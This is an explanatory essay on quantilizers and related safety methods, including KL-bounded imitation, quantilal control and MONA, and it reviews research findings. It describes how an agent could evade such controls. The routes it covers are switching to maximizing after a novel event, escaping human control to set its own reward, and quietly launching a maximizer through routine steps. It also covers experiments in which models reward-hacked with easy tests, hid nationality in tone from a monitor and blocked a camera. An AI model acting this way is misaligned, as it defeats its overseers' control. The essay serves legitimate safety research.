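The argument is correct about scores, but the bound is on harm. A maximizer that always picks from the same list will take the same strategy every time. If that strategy is perverse, the maximizer is certain to take it, whereas a quantilizer takes it at most 1/q times as often as γ does. The difference disappears if the maximizer gets a fresh list of draws from γ for each decision. But that maximizer is best-of-N, which has the same bound on harm as a quantilizer, and people don't worry about a maximizer that can only choose among 100 fresh proposals from a trusted expert.

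The second half of the argument also depends on a base distribution that covers all possible strategies and favours those with short descriptions, which is very different from the one Taylor had in mind. A short instruction to write and run a dangerous program could be quite likely under that distribution, while a human health official would hardly ever choose it. The critics are right that mild selection does not make an agent safe if dangerous strategies are common in its base distribution.

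### Cutting off the top of the ranking

Skipping the highest-scoring actions, as in the earlier variant of the cancer example, does not improve the guarantee. Each action in a lower band of the same width is still 1/q times as likely as under γ, so an adversary can do just as much damage there, and the band's average score is lower.

This argument assumes that the designers know nothing about how errors vary with the score. If they know that errors grow quickly near the top, excluding the highest-scoring plans can be the best policy. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a plan at about the 90th percentile of scores has an expected true worth of about 1.0, while the best-scoring of 10,000 plans is worth only 0.03. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages about 0.75, because it sometimes draws a plan from the extreme top.

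The agent would not need to choose at random if its designers knew the exact distributions of true worth and error. They could calculate the best percentile and have the agent take the plan there every time. Random choice protects against harm when designers don't know where to expect errors.

But they would have to be right about those distributions. If the errors followed a bell curve like the one for true worth, the plan at the 90th percentile would be worth about 0.9, and the best-scoring plan of 10,000 would be worth 2.7. The two cases differ mainly in how often very large errors occur, which is also what designers have the least data about. And since error and true worth are not independent in the cancer case, a perverse plan with a slightly less extreme score could be among those the agent had decided to consider.

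## Where the distribution of typical actions comes from

A quantilizer will rarely spread a second fatal illness only if γ already makes that plan rare. MIRI warns that the method depends strongly on how designers specify γ. The condition is plausible for mass killing, which hardly any health official would choose, but less plausible for milder ways of defeating the goal. Suppose one official in 100 would quietly narrow the definition of cancer, and this would lower the recorded rate more than any honest programme could. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then narrow the definition one time in ten, and one with q = 0.01 would do it every time.

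If the perverse plans score highest and make up at least a fraction q of γ, the quantilizer is certain to pick one of them. It protects people from strategies that the trusted source would almost never use, but it makes that source's more common perverse plans more frequent.

### When enough good plans exist

γ must also contain enough good plans. Imagine a chart that plots every plan's proxy score against its hidden cost. Quantilization works well if the chart shows many harmless but mediocre plans, fewer plans that score well and do little harm, and far fewer that score even higher and do great harm. The cancer example has this shape. If officials replaced the excellent programmes with modest extensions of screening, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose those extensions 999 times in 1,000 and the perverse plan once. Its average result after hidden cost would fall from 10.1 to about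 −4.9, although the perverse plan would be no more common than before.

If every high-scoring plan did great harm, no value of q would produce a plan that was both effective and safe, so the designers would have to change how plans are scored.

A variant of the quantilizer replaces q with a score threshold. It keeps every plan that scores within, say, 20 per cent of the best available score, then draws from those plans in proportion to γ. This avoids mediocre plans, but it is more likely to leave only harmful ones. In the cancer example, the perverse plan scores 100 and no other plan scores above 20, so the variant would choose the perverse plan every time.

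Capping the score makes this variant much safer. If no plan can score more than 20, the perverse plan ties with the excellent programmes, and the agent chooses it only one time in 1,000. The designers get the same result as with q = 0.01 without having to find that value.

They still need to know that a safe plan can reach the cap. For a simple task, they can arrange this themselves. For example, they could give an AI whose job is to make one paperclip some steel, a furnace and a pair of mechanical arms. People can see how to make a paperclip with that equipment, and if one safe method exists, many slight variations on it probably do too. It is harder to be sure that a safe plan exists for curing cancer, since nobody knows a method that works.

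### Records and predictions of human behaviour

*Superintelligence* provides no trusted distribution of actions for designers to start from, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where one would come from. Taylor suggests using human behaviour, which designers could record or predict.

Records of past decisions are the most direct source. A quantilizer could rank 10,000 recorded decisions by score and copy one of the best 100. It would only do things that a person had done before, though perhaps in circumstances that no longer apply. A programme that suited one country in 1995 could be useless in another today. The best-scoring decisions may also include those of officials who falsified their figures, and if there were 100 such decisions, they might be the only ones the quantilizer could copy.

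A model that predicts human behaviour can supply probabilities for situations that the records do not cover, but a very accurate model might leave the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. If the model gave a 99.99 per cent chance that an official would extend breast screening, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would extend it at least 99 per cent of the time, however well the alternatives scored. A less accurate model would leave more options, but some of them would come from the model's errors, and the quantilizer would favour whichever errors scored well.

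Designers could deliberately add variety, since people miss many reasonable plans only because they don't think of them. The designers could ask the model what an official would do after seeing the options in a different order, or after hearing a few random words, and combine the answers. The changes would have to suit the decision. For example, varying the room's temperature is a poor way to generate alternatives when the decision is whether to wear a jacket, because the temperature affects whether a jacket is needed.

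γ need not come from people at all. Designers could give more probability to actions with smaller side effects, which would avoid modelling humans but would require a reliable measure of side effects. They could also give every available action the same probability, which is simpler and probably worse. A proof in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* covers quantilizers of this kind. Roughly, if one set of outcomes contains many more options than another, then for most goals the agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set. Power usually keeps more options open, so this amounts to a tendency to seek it.

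The same work conjectures that the result extends to any γ in which every option in the larger set is at least as probable as any option in the smaller one. A γ based on human behaviour would normally fail that condition, because people seldom try to seize power even when they could. This is a good reason to base γ on human behaviour, even though it is hard to model.

### Plans from a generative model

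In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn suggests training a language model on human writing, then asking it for the plan of a good person who wants to accomplish the task. The model might imitate someone who mistakenly believes they are good, since that person's plan would also fit the request.

Asking the model to write as a good and extremely capable person should produce better plans, but it also increases the risk of harm. Jermyn imagines the model writing as a biologist whose valuable invention happens to make engineered pandemics easier. The model can produce such a plan before anyone ranks the plans by score.

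If designers keep only plans with a property that one plan in 1,000 has, they can make any particular plan up to 1,000 times as likely. If they then quantilize with q = 0.01, it can become up to 100,000 times as likely. The perverse cancer plan started at 1 in 100,000, so in the worst case it would become certain. A prompt selects plans less exactly than this, but asking for exceptional people increases risk in the same way as picking exceptional plans.

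Jermyn therefore doubts that quantilizing adds much safety beyond what the generative model provides. As q falls, the selected plans may come from a biologist more capable than any alive, a real biologist having the best insight of their life, or the model's imitation of a deceptive AI posing as a human biologist. He has no solution to the last danger, and suspects that the computation would be better used on a larger model.

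One reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of agent when the training distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering, not to make generative models safer. This defence seems fair, and it agrees with the cancer example, in which moderate filtering gave much better results than imitation. The reader thought the statistical trade-off mattered less than the possibility that the training distribution was already unsafe. They also suggested reducing the computation needed for sampling by training a second model on the selected plans, so that it would produce good ones directly.

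Another reader proposed training on records that include the reward each action earned. Designers could then ask the model for an action from the top 5 per cent, which would make it a quantilizer without any separate ranking. They could also feed its outputs back as training data, so that the standard for a good result gradually rose. Jermyn replied that a gradual path could still lead from an average human to a dangerous system. If each round of feedback kept only the top 5 per cent of the previous round, three rounds could make an action up to 8,000 times as likely as it was at the start. The bound on harm would have to use the original γ, since each later γ would already reflect earlier selection.

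### How finely to describe an action

Whether a plan looks ordinary can depend on its description. Suppose an official plans to raise the legal limit on salt in food so far that many people die of heart disease before they are old enough to get cancer. The plan looks ordinary if it is described only as "change the salt limit", because officials do that fairly often, but it is bizarre when described in full.

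If a quantilizer draws complete plans, no group of plans can become more than 1/q times as likely, however the designers group them. But if the quantilizer draws only a heading, and another program fills in the details by looking for the salt limit that lowers the cancer rate most, that program is a maximizer and γ does not restrict its choice.

Designers could avoid this by describing every action in full, including quantities and dates. But then hardly any two recorded plans would be identical, so the records would give no useful estimate of how often people choose a particular plan. Designers would need a model to estimate which new plans resemble the recorded ones. Similar wording is a poor guide to similar effects, because changing a limit from 5 grams to 50 grams adds only one character but allows ten times as much.

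The problem is worse if γ gives every listed action the same probability. Splitting one plan into many then changes the probability of every plan on the list, as with the thousand versions of the heart disease plan.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

A model of a trusted person will usually assign some probability to actions that person would never take. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an optimizer can exploit this. The paper's agents are constrained by a limit on KL divergence from the model, not by a quantilizer's limit, but the weakness comes from the model itself, so it matters for quantilizers too.

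Suppose an official would never spread a disease, but the model gives that action a probability of 1 in 10,000. The model is an almost perfect imitation by the usual measure, since it predicts what the official does almost as well as possible. Yet a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could spread the disease one time in 100. The bound on harm still holds relative to the model's γ, but it no longer guarantees anything about harm relative to the official.

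More training data does not necessarily remove the problem. Cohen and colleagues study a Bayesian imitator, which gives each hypothesis about a person's behavior more weight the better it has predicted the person's past actions. They use an idealized method called Solomonoff induction, in which the hypotheses are computer programs. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its starting weight, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

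A program that predicts health officials well could be altered by adding an invented exception, so that it predicts they will do whatever raises the proxy score most once people over 100 outnumber newborn babies for the first time. Until that happens, the original and altered programs make identical predictions, so no record of past behaviour can distinguish them, and the altered program loses weight only for its extra length. If the exception takes 30 bits to write, the altered program keeps about a billionth of the original's weight, however many harmless decisions the officials make before then.

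The same exception can go into every program the imitator considers. The imitator therefore assigns an overall probability of at least one in a billion to the officials becoming maximizers once the event occurs. An optimizer can behave normally until then and switch to maximizing while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator to no more than about 30 bits.

Cohen and colleagues prove this in general in their Theorem 1. After an event that has never happened before, an agent can get arbitrarily close to the highest possible score while diverging only a limited amount from the imitator over the rest of its life. The limit is a fixed overhead plus the lengths of the shortest programs that specify the score, the event, and a number combining the agent's target score with the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. The limit does not depend on how safe the people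 being imitated were or how long the agent will run. It is loose if the event takes a long program to describe, so the danger comes from simple new events.

More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event in a person's past month with the simplest in their second month of life, when nearly everything was new. They also prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. A developer who collected vastly more data could therefore allow the agent hardly any more divergence. Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

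The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy can fit within the divergence limit, but whether that policy is harmful depends on the score. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that can permanently get nearly maximal reward only by escaping human control and setting its own reward. In that case, the conclusion is serious. The further number is harder to interpret, and they accept that making it simple may require a somewhat lower score.

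They call the fixed overhead small, but instructions for planning and updating beliefs would probably take hundreds or thousands of bits, far more than the 30 in the example. An agent with a lifetime budget that large could still switch. A quantilizer that drew one complete policy with q = 0.01 would be much less exposed, because it could make a policy at most 100 times as likely, and a probability of 2^-1000 would still be negligible after that increase. But the theorem gives only a minimum for the perverse policy's probability, and a real imitator might assign it a far higher one.

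### The experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model whose base version had learned only to predict text. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while the base model wrote the student's replies. Another program scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so shorter exchanges allowed more rewards.

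The agent could diverge from the base model by at most 10 or 20 nats in total over the whole conversation. A nat is about 1.44 bits. A limit of 10 nats would let an agent always do something that the base model would do about one time in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, but discarded one of the four because that agent earned much less reward than the others.

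The agents, in the role of teacher, learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tended to get an empty reply from the student, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. They used most of their budget on the first few silences, because once a conversation contained several empty lines, the base model also assigned a higher probability to more of them. A budget of 20 nats also let the agent switch from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that switch, and the agent achieved silence less reliably.

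GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, then compared pairs of transcripts without being given the theory. It usually preferred the teacher that had stayed closer to the base model.

| Teachers compared | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
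| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The 95 per cent margins of error were between about 2 and 5 percentage points, so chance does not explain these preferences. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often and the 20-nat agents were silent more often, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

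They argue that the agents strayed further from human behaviour than from the model, because real teachers would not answer a student with repeated silence even once in 22,000 conversations. That seems right for teachers. But Mixtral learned from many kinds of text, which may well include blank templates and broken transcripts, so its estimate of the probability of silence could have been more accurate than they suggest. If so, the experiment also shows the danger of trusting a γ that includes much more than the behaviour designers wanted to copy.

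The experiment supports only part of the theory. The optimizer found a simple behaviour, silence, that the imitator had not ruled out, and then continued it with little penalty. This does not show that high-scoring strategies are generally simple, because silence would have been simple under any score. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that both the model and the training were too weak to test the full prediction.

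### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy uses an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda described in 2022. The imitator ranks its hypotheses by weight and discards those with too little weight compared with the ones above them. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis assigns to it. When the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

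This example uses invented figures for three hypotheses about what an official would do.

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend screening | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Fund a leaflet campaign | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Spread heart disease | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.3 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the hypotheses and give the deadly plan some probability, but the cautious imitator gives it none because two of the hypotheses rule it out. Cohen and colleagues summarize the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

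If the true description of the official remains among the hypotheses, the cautious imitator can never make an action more likely than the official would. If that description was included at the start, a low enough threshold for discarding hypotheses keeps it there with high probability. A quantilizer could then use the imitator's lower probabilities, divided by q, as upper limits on the probabilities of its own actions, and ask for help when those limits added up to less than 1. This would restore the bound of k/q relative to the official's own behaviour, apart from any harm done by waiting for help.

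The drawback is that people must remain available to help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cube of the imitator's chance of asking for help, summed over all steps, is finite. Requests therefore become rare eventually, but the total can still be large. For example, a chance of asking equal to 1 divided by the square root of the number of decisions so far would satisfy the theorem and produce about 2,000 requests in the first million decisions. That might be acceptable for health plans, but not for an agent that has to react within seconds.

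Nobody can run this imitator exactly, because it considers too many hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, using the lowest probability from any model in place of the lowest from any hypothesis. They hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models could make the same mistake. In the example, three models that all resembled hypothesis B would give the deadly plan a probability of 0.1.

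*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead builds caution into the scores, by training a reward model to err on the low side. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model is trained using scores from a reward model based on people's judgements. Removing the KL penalty made the results much worse with an ordinary reward model, but with the pessimistic one, language models trained without the penalty did better than those trained with it.

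This is encouraging, because an agent whose reward model scores plans cautiously enough might not need to stay close to typical behaviour. But the reward model would have to give low scores to harmful plans unlike any it had seen in training, and good results on familiar kinds of tasks do not establish that it would.

### The price of excluding unusual plans

The filter makes brilliant plans, like AlphaGo's Move 37, unlikely along with terrible ones. Suppose the cancer example also included a real cure that scored 100, had no hidden harm and was as rare among officials as the perverse plan. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer would choose each plan one time in 1,000. Cutting q to 0.00002 would leave only those two plans, with an even chance of a cure or mass death.

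Jermyn likewise argues that a model that imitates a good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own proposal. They expect it to allow performance somewhat above human level without catastrophe, but not the best that a superhuman system could achieve.

Designers lose less by restricting an agent to typical actions when those actions can lead to an extraordinary result. A chemist who tests thousands of compounds does nothing unusual on any given day, even if one of the compounds is an unprecedented cure. Designers may therefore lose much less by applying γ to the choice of experiments than to the choice of treatments.

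Taylor's "targeted-impact" quantilization aims to gain more of the benefits of maximization without a proportional increase in cost. MIRI says it requires the quantilizer to have a low impact in some restricted domain, but not necessarily overall. Jermyn could not follow the argument because the variant seemed to lead to the same algorithm as ordinary quantilization, and he asked readers to explain where the improvement came from.

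One possible answer is to keep the same algorithm but change γ and count only certain harms. Suppose the designers want to protect everything outside a sealed laboratory, and γ picks molecules at random for testing inside it. A human chemist would be unlikely to pick most of these molecules, but a random pick might do almost no harm outside, say an average of 10⁻¹² on some scale. The designers could then set q to one in a billion and search very hard for a cure, while keeping the expected harm outside the laboratory to at most 0.001. That limit would cover only the tests, so doctors would still have to check the winning molecule as carefully as any other new drug before anyone gave it to patients.

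## Sequences of actions and delegated work

The bound of k/q covers a single choice, such as picking a molecule to test. Running a national cancer programme takes hundreds of choices, and an agent that quantilizes each of them separately can arrive at a combination that hardly any person would choose. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent makes one decision after another.

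Suppose an AI makes ten monthly decisions about a health budget (the figures are invented). Each month, one option would harm heart patients, such as closing a cardiac ward, ending a subsidy for blood-pressure drugs or slightly raising the limit on salt in bread. Each has an ordinary justification, usually cost, and officials would choose it one time in ten. If their monthly choices are independent, they would choose all ten harmful options one time in 10 billion. Together, these choices kill so many people in middle age that far fewer live long enough to get cancer.

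Suppose the AI quantilizes each month's decision with q = 0.1 and ranks the options by their expected effect on the eventual cancer rate. If the cut ranks highest every month, it takes up the whole top tenth of γ, so the AI is certain to make all ten cuts.

Given what has already happened, no action at any step becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under γ. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a sequence of n steps can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. For ten steps at q = 0.1, that is a factor of 10 billion.

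A γ that accounts for earlier decisions gives some protection. If officials who had seen nine cuts would make the tenth only one time in 1,000, the AI would make it at most one time in 100. But the designers would need to know what officials do after nine cuts, and past records are unlikely to include that situation.

The designers could also raise q. To keep the total factor at 10 over ten steps, they would need a q of about 0.79, so the agent would discard only the worst fifth of γ at each step. Over 1,000 steps, they would need a q of about 0.998, and the agent would do almost nothing but imitate γ.

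### Harms that add up and harms that come from the combination

Compounding does much less damage if the harm from each step doesn't depend on the other steps. Suppose the hidden cost of each decision averages at most k under γ, whatever has happened before. A quantilizer's expected cost is then at most k/q per step, or n × k/q over n steps. With k = 0.1 and q = 0.1, the expected cost of ten steps is at most 10, compared with at most 1 for the officials, which is the same ratio as for a single choice.

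For the heart cuts, suppose instead that any nine do no harm, because patients can still get treatment somewhere, but that all ten together have a hidden cost of 10,000. The officials make all ten cuts so rarely that their average hidden cost is one millionth, while the AI's is 10,000.

Taylor gives a more extreme example, in which a trading program buys or sells one share every minute and γ gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer records the trades as zeros and ones, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. The trading program could therefore choose trades that write out the code of a dangerous AI. No single trade would be more than twice as likely as under γ, so designers who assumed that the total harm was the sum of the harm from each trade would conclude that the program was at most twice as harmful as random trading. But random trading would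 produce that code with a probability of only 1 in 2^1,000,000.

Taylor does not expect a program that quantilizes each trade separately to do this. Taylor uses the example to warn against assuming that harms add up, and Taylor's intuition is that separate quantilizing is usually safe. That seems right when the choices are separate, as when a program ranks each trade only by its own profit. It is much less convincing when an agent ranks every step by the same distant result, because the steps then all tend toward that result. An agent that predicts consequences better than people do could bring about an outcome nobody wanted using only actions that people ordinarily take.

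### Choosing a whole policy at once

The designers could instead quantilize once, over complete policies, which are rules that give an action for every situation the agent might meet. The agent ranks these policies by their expected final score, draws one from the top fraction q of γ and follows it to the end. No policy becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ, however many steps it involves. The expected hidden harm is therefore at most k/q, where k is now the average hidden harm of a complete policy under γ. With q = 0.1, the chance of all ten heart cuts is at most one in a billion.

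Taylor compares the two approaches in a two-round game. In each round, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. Under γ, every number is equally likely, and q is 1/8. An agent that quantilizes each round separately always names two numbers above 0.875, which a random player would do one time in 64. An agent that quantilizes the whole game draws from all pairs that sum to at least 1.5, which a random player would produce one time in eight. If all the hidden harm comes from pairs in which both numbers exceed 0.875, the separate method does 64 times as much harm on average as random play, and the whole-game method does 8 times as much.

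The separate method has a higher average score, about 1.88 against 1.67, but only because it selects more strongly. With a q of about 0.35 in each round, it would have the same worst-case factor of 8, and its average would fall to about 1.65. Quantilizing the whole game therefore gives a slightly higher average score for the same worst-case guarantee.

On long tasks, a whole-policy quantilizer does little better than imitation. Suppose a task has 100 independent steps, the total score is the sum of the step scores, and each step's score is normally distributed under γ with a standard deviation of 1. Quantilizing each step with q = 0.01 gains about 2.7 points per step over imitation. Quantilizing the whole policy with the same q gains only about 0.27 points per step, because good and bad steps largely cancel out and even the best 1 per cent of policies contain many mediocre steps.

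The method is also hard to carry out. Developers can sample policies instead of listing them all, but they have to predict all the effects of each sampled policy before the agent starts. For a programme that lasts years, many of those predictions will be badly wrong, and the ranking will favour policies whose results the developers overestimate.

A γ based on human behaviour also requires demonstrations of complete policies. A health ministry might have records of 10,000 budget decisions but of only a few cancer programmes that the same people ran from start to finish. Giving every possible policy the same probability would remove this need but might make dangerous policies too common.

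### Quantilal control

In two LessWrong posts from April 2018, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy describes quantilal control, a version of quantilization for sequences of actions. It assumes that the world is a finite Markov decision process, meaning that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the chance of moving to any given state depends only on the current state and the action. It also assumes that the agent knows these chances.

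The reward and the hidden cost depend only on the current state, not on how the agent reached it. As before, the cost is unknown but never negative. It averages at most η when the agent follows a reference policy, which takes the place of γ.

In the worst case, all the cost falls on the state that the agent visits too often. If the reference policy spends 1 per cent of its time in some state and the agent spends 10 per cent there, the agent's average cost could be ten times η. A quantilal policy is one that maximizes

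average reward − η × R

where R is the largest ratio, over all states, between the share of time the agent spends in a state and the share the reference policy spends there. (If later rewards count for less, so does time spent in later states.) The agent cannot simply draw from the best states, as an ordinary quantilizer draws from the best actions, because it may have to pass through some states to reach others.

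Kosoy proves that some quantilal policy depends only on the current state and the time. If the value of later rewards shrinks by a constant factor at each step, the policy need not depend on the time either. A computer can find such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so in this setting quantilization is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

However long the period, the guarantee also never falls below the reference policy's average reward minus η, because the agent could always follow the reference policy. By contrast, the factor of (1/q)ⁿ for separate quantilizing grows without limit as n increases.

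Whether quantilal control would prevent the heart cuts depends on what counts as a state. If each state includes the cuts made so far, officials hardly ever reach the state "all ten cuts made", and an agent with R no greater than 10 would hardly ever reach it either. If each state includes only the current month's budget, the tenth cut looks the same as the first. The hidden cost then depends on something outside the state, which violates Kosoy's assumption, so the guarantee does not apply.

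Putting the whole past into the state would solve this in principle, but the number of states soon becomes unmanageable. Taylor's trading example would have more than 2 to the power of a million states, so even an algorithm that is efficient for its number of states could never finish. In practice, designers would have to know which features of the past might matter. Kosoy also left for future work cases where the agent does not know in advance how the world responds or cannot fully observe the state.

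### Whether a quantilizer would hand its task to a maximizer

An agent could also escape its restrictions in a single step by giving the job to an unrestricted agent. A satisficer has no reason to avoid this, because a maximizer would easily reach the satisficer's threshold. MIRI argues that maximizing can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If one official in a million would build a maximizer to run the cancer programme, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most one time in 10,000, however well the maximizer would score. Arbital treats this resistance to building stronger optimizers as the most important idea in quantilization.

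The argument depends on delegation being rare under γ. In 2015, when Taylor proposed the quantilizer, nobody could have handed a cancer programme to a capable AI agent. Programmers now commonly launch AI agents and leave them to finish a job, and health officials may come to do the same.

Suppose one official in 20 would hand the programme to an AI agent, and this option had the highest expected score. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 would then choose it every time. If the AI agent were a maximizer that spread heart disease, the bound would offer no protection, because the officials themselves would cause a catastrophe one time in 20.

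People would presumably stop launching agents that did so much harm. A more realistic danger is that γ comes from a period when AI agents were weak and handing work to them was safe. The designers would see that delegation was common and had done little damage, and would estimate a low k. The quantilizer could then launch a much stronger agent, and the action would still look like something people often do. It also might not favor safer types of agent. If people were equally likely to launch a quantilizer or a maximizer, launching the maximizer would usually rank higher because it would lead to a better score.

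Designers could base γ on people who work without AI agents, or remove delegation from the list of actions. Either way, they would have to decide what counts as delegation. Arbital points out that even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a target, and many possible devices fall between a thermostat and a second AI. In its view, building an AI that optimizes hard should not count as a mild solution, even if building it takes little effort, but building one as mild as the original might.

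Even mild delegation can multiply the harm that quantilizers do. If an agent launched by an official has an average hidden cost of k/q, a quantilizer that chooses among such launches could have an average hidden cost of k/q². At q = 0.1, a chain of three quantilizers, each launching the next, could do 1,000 times as much harm as γ.

An agent that quantilizes each step separately might also build a maximizer without choosing any action that looks like delegation. It could rent a server, download a model, write a short script and give it a password, all of which are routine for a programmer. The rarity of building a maximizer protects people only if γ applies to the whole plan, or if it depends on what the earlier steps are leading to.

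### One step at a time with human approval

An agent would favour the heart cuts only if it ranked each step by its effect on the eventual cancer rate. Another of Kosoy's proposals removes that incentive. The agent quantilizes over short stretches of activity and scores each stretch by how good the user thinks the situation is at its end. In chess, such an agent would keep reaching positions that the user recognised as good but would have needed luck to reach alone. It would play much better than the user, though not as well as an unrestricted program. One objection is that computers are so much better at chess than people that people will have misjudged many of the moves that both rate highly.

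Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, but they changed how the agent learns instead of filtering its actions. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to the rewards that follow it, including much later ones. MONA strengthens it according to only two things:

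action's score = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer bases the approval on an estimate of how useful the action will be later, without seeing what actually happens. In the cancer example, closing a cardiac ward would earn a high score only if it brought an immediate reward or the overseer expected good to come of it. A fall in the cancer rate years later would not encourage the closure. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a simplified causal model, that this removes the agent's incentive to influence later states and rewards. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's approval of its current action.

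Experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, two of which used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second language model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but far too easy, sometimes with the same answer for every test, and then to write a poor program that passed them. This model scored high in training but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but did better on the separate tests.

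Both models received the same rewards, but ordinary training also credited the model's test-writing with the marks its program earned later, which reinforced writing easy tests. To leave room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues told the model at the start that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They think this affected what the model learned, so the experiment is only a rough guide to how a normal coding model would behave.

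In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, without mentioning either nationality, and its decisions followed the tone. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, performance fell sharply for the ordinary model but not for the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

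The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but it doesn't show that the monitor caused it. The monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten application. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding such mentions, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

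The third setting was a simple grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each block it pushed into the hole, and the task was meant to end when the camera detected the first block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to hide the hole from the camera, then pushed in both. An agent that planned only one step ahead, using accurate approval scores, pushed in one block as intended. When the researchers made the approval scores very inaccurate, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to do the task well, but it could still do that without learning to block the camera.

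These settings were small and built to contain a multi-step hack, so they suit a first test of the mechanism but provide little evidence about how often such hacks arise elsewhere. In a fourth setting, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding information in their opening bids, but settled on competitive bidding under both ordinary training and MONA. Since ordinary training did not produce collusion, the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents it.

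The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In another version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the final decision, and approval for a rewritten application depended on that decision's outcome. The agent quickly learned to influence the copy through tone, and the copy's decisions depended on nationality again. Using experts to judge each action may not be safe either. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who relies on a prediction market. The traders notice the coded nationality and correctly predict a high score without mentioning the problem, so the overseer would unknowingly approve the hack.

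MONA does not prevent reward hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA also does not guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step hacks. It removes a reward for them, but an agent might still find such a hack by accident or have learned to hack rewards elsewhere.

MONA also gives up some good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA, because people could not see beforehand why it was good. They still expect MONA to outperform imitation sometimes. They prove that the agent will score at least as well as an expert if the approval for each action equals the result the expert would get by taking over afterwards. They do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks developers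 could usually detect and correct, but think it may become necessary for much more capable ones.

Farquhar and colleagues criticise quantilization because it is hard to choose how well the agent should be allowed to do and to set the right distribution. Both objections are sound, since designers rarely know k and the bound's usefulness depends on the choice of γ. MONA avoids both choices, but its designers must choose a step size and find an overseer who can judge each step. *MONA* recommends keeping steps well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm.

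Overseeing an agent is difficult when it can delegate. Launching another AI is a single action, but an overseer who approves it may be approving thousands of later actions by an agent that was trained in the ordinary way.

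## Tests in simulated tasks and in language models

Researchers tested quantilizers directly on small simulated tasks in 2017 and 2019. Searches have found no later direct tests. There is much more evidence about best-of-N and the KL penalty, two related methods that developers use with language models.

### A grid with one false tile

The 2017 test, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, used a grid of 25 tiles. At each step, an agent moved to a neighbouring tile or stayed put, and received the reward for its tile. Most tiles gave a reward of 0.1, and one, two or four goal tiles gave 0.9. One more tile had the highest proxy reward, 1, but a true reward of 0.

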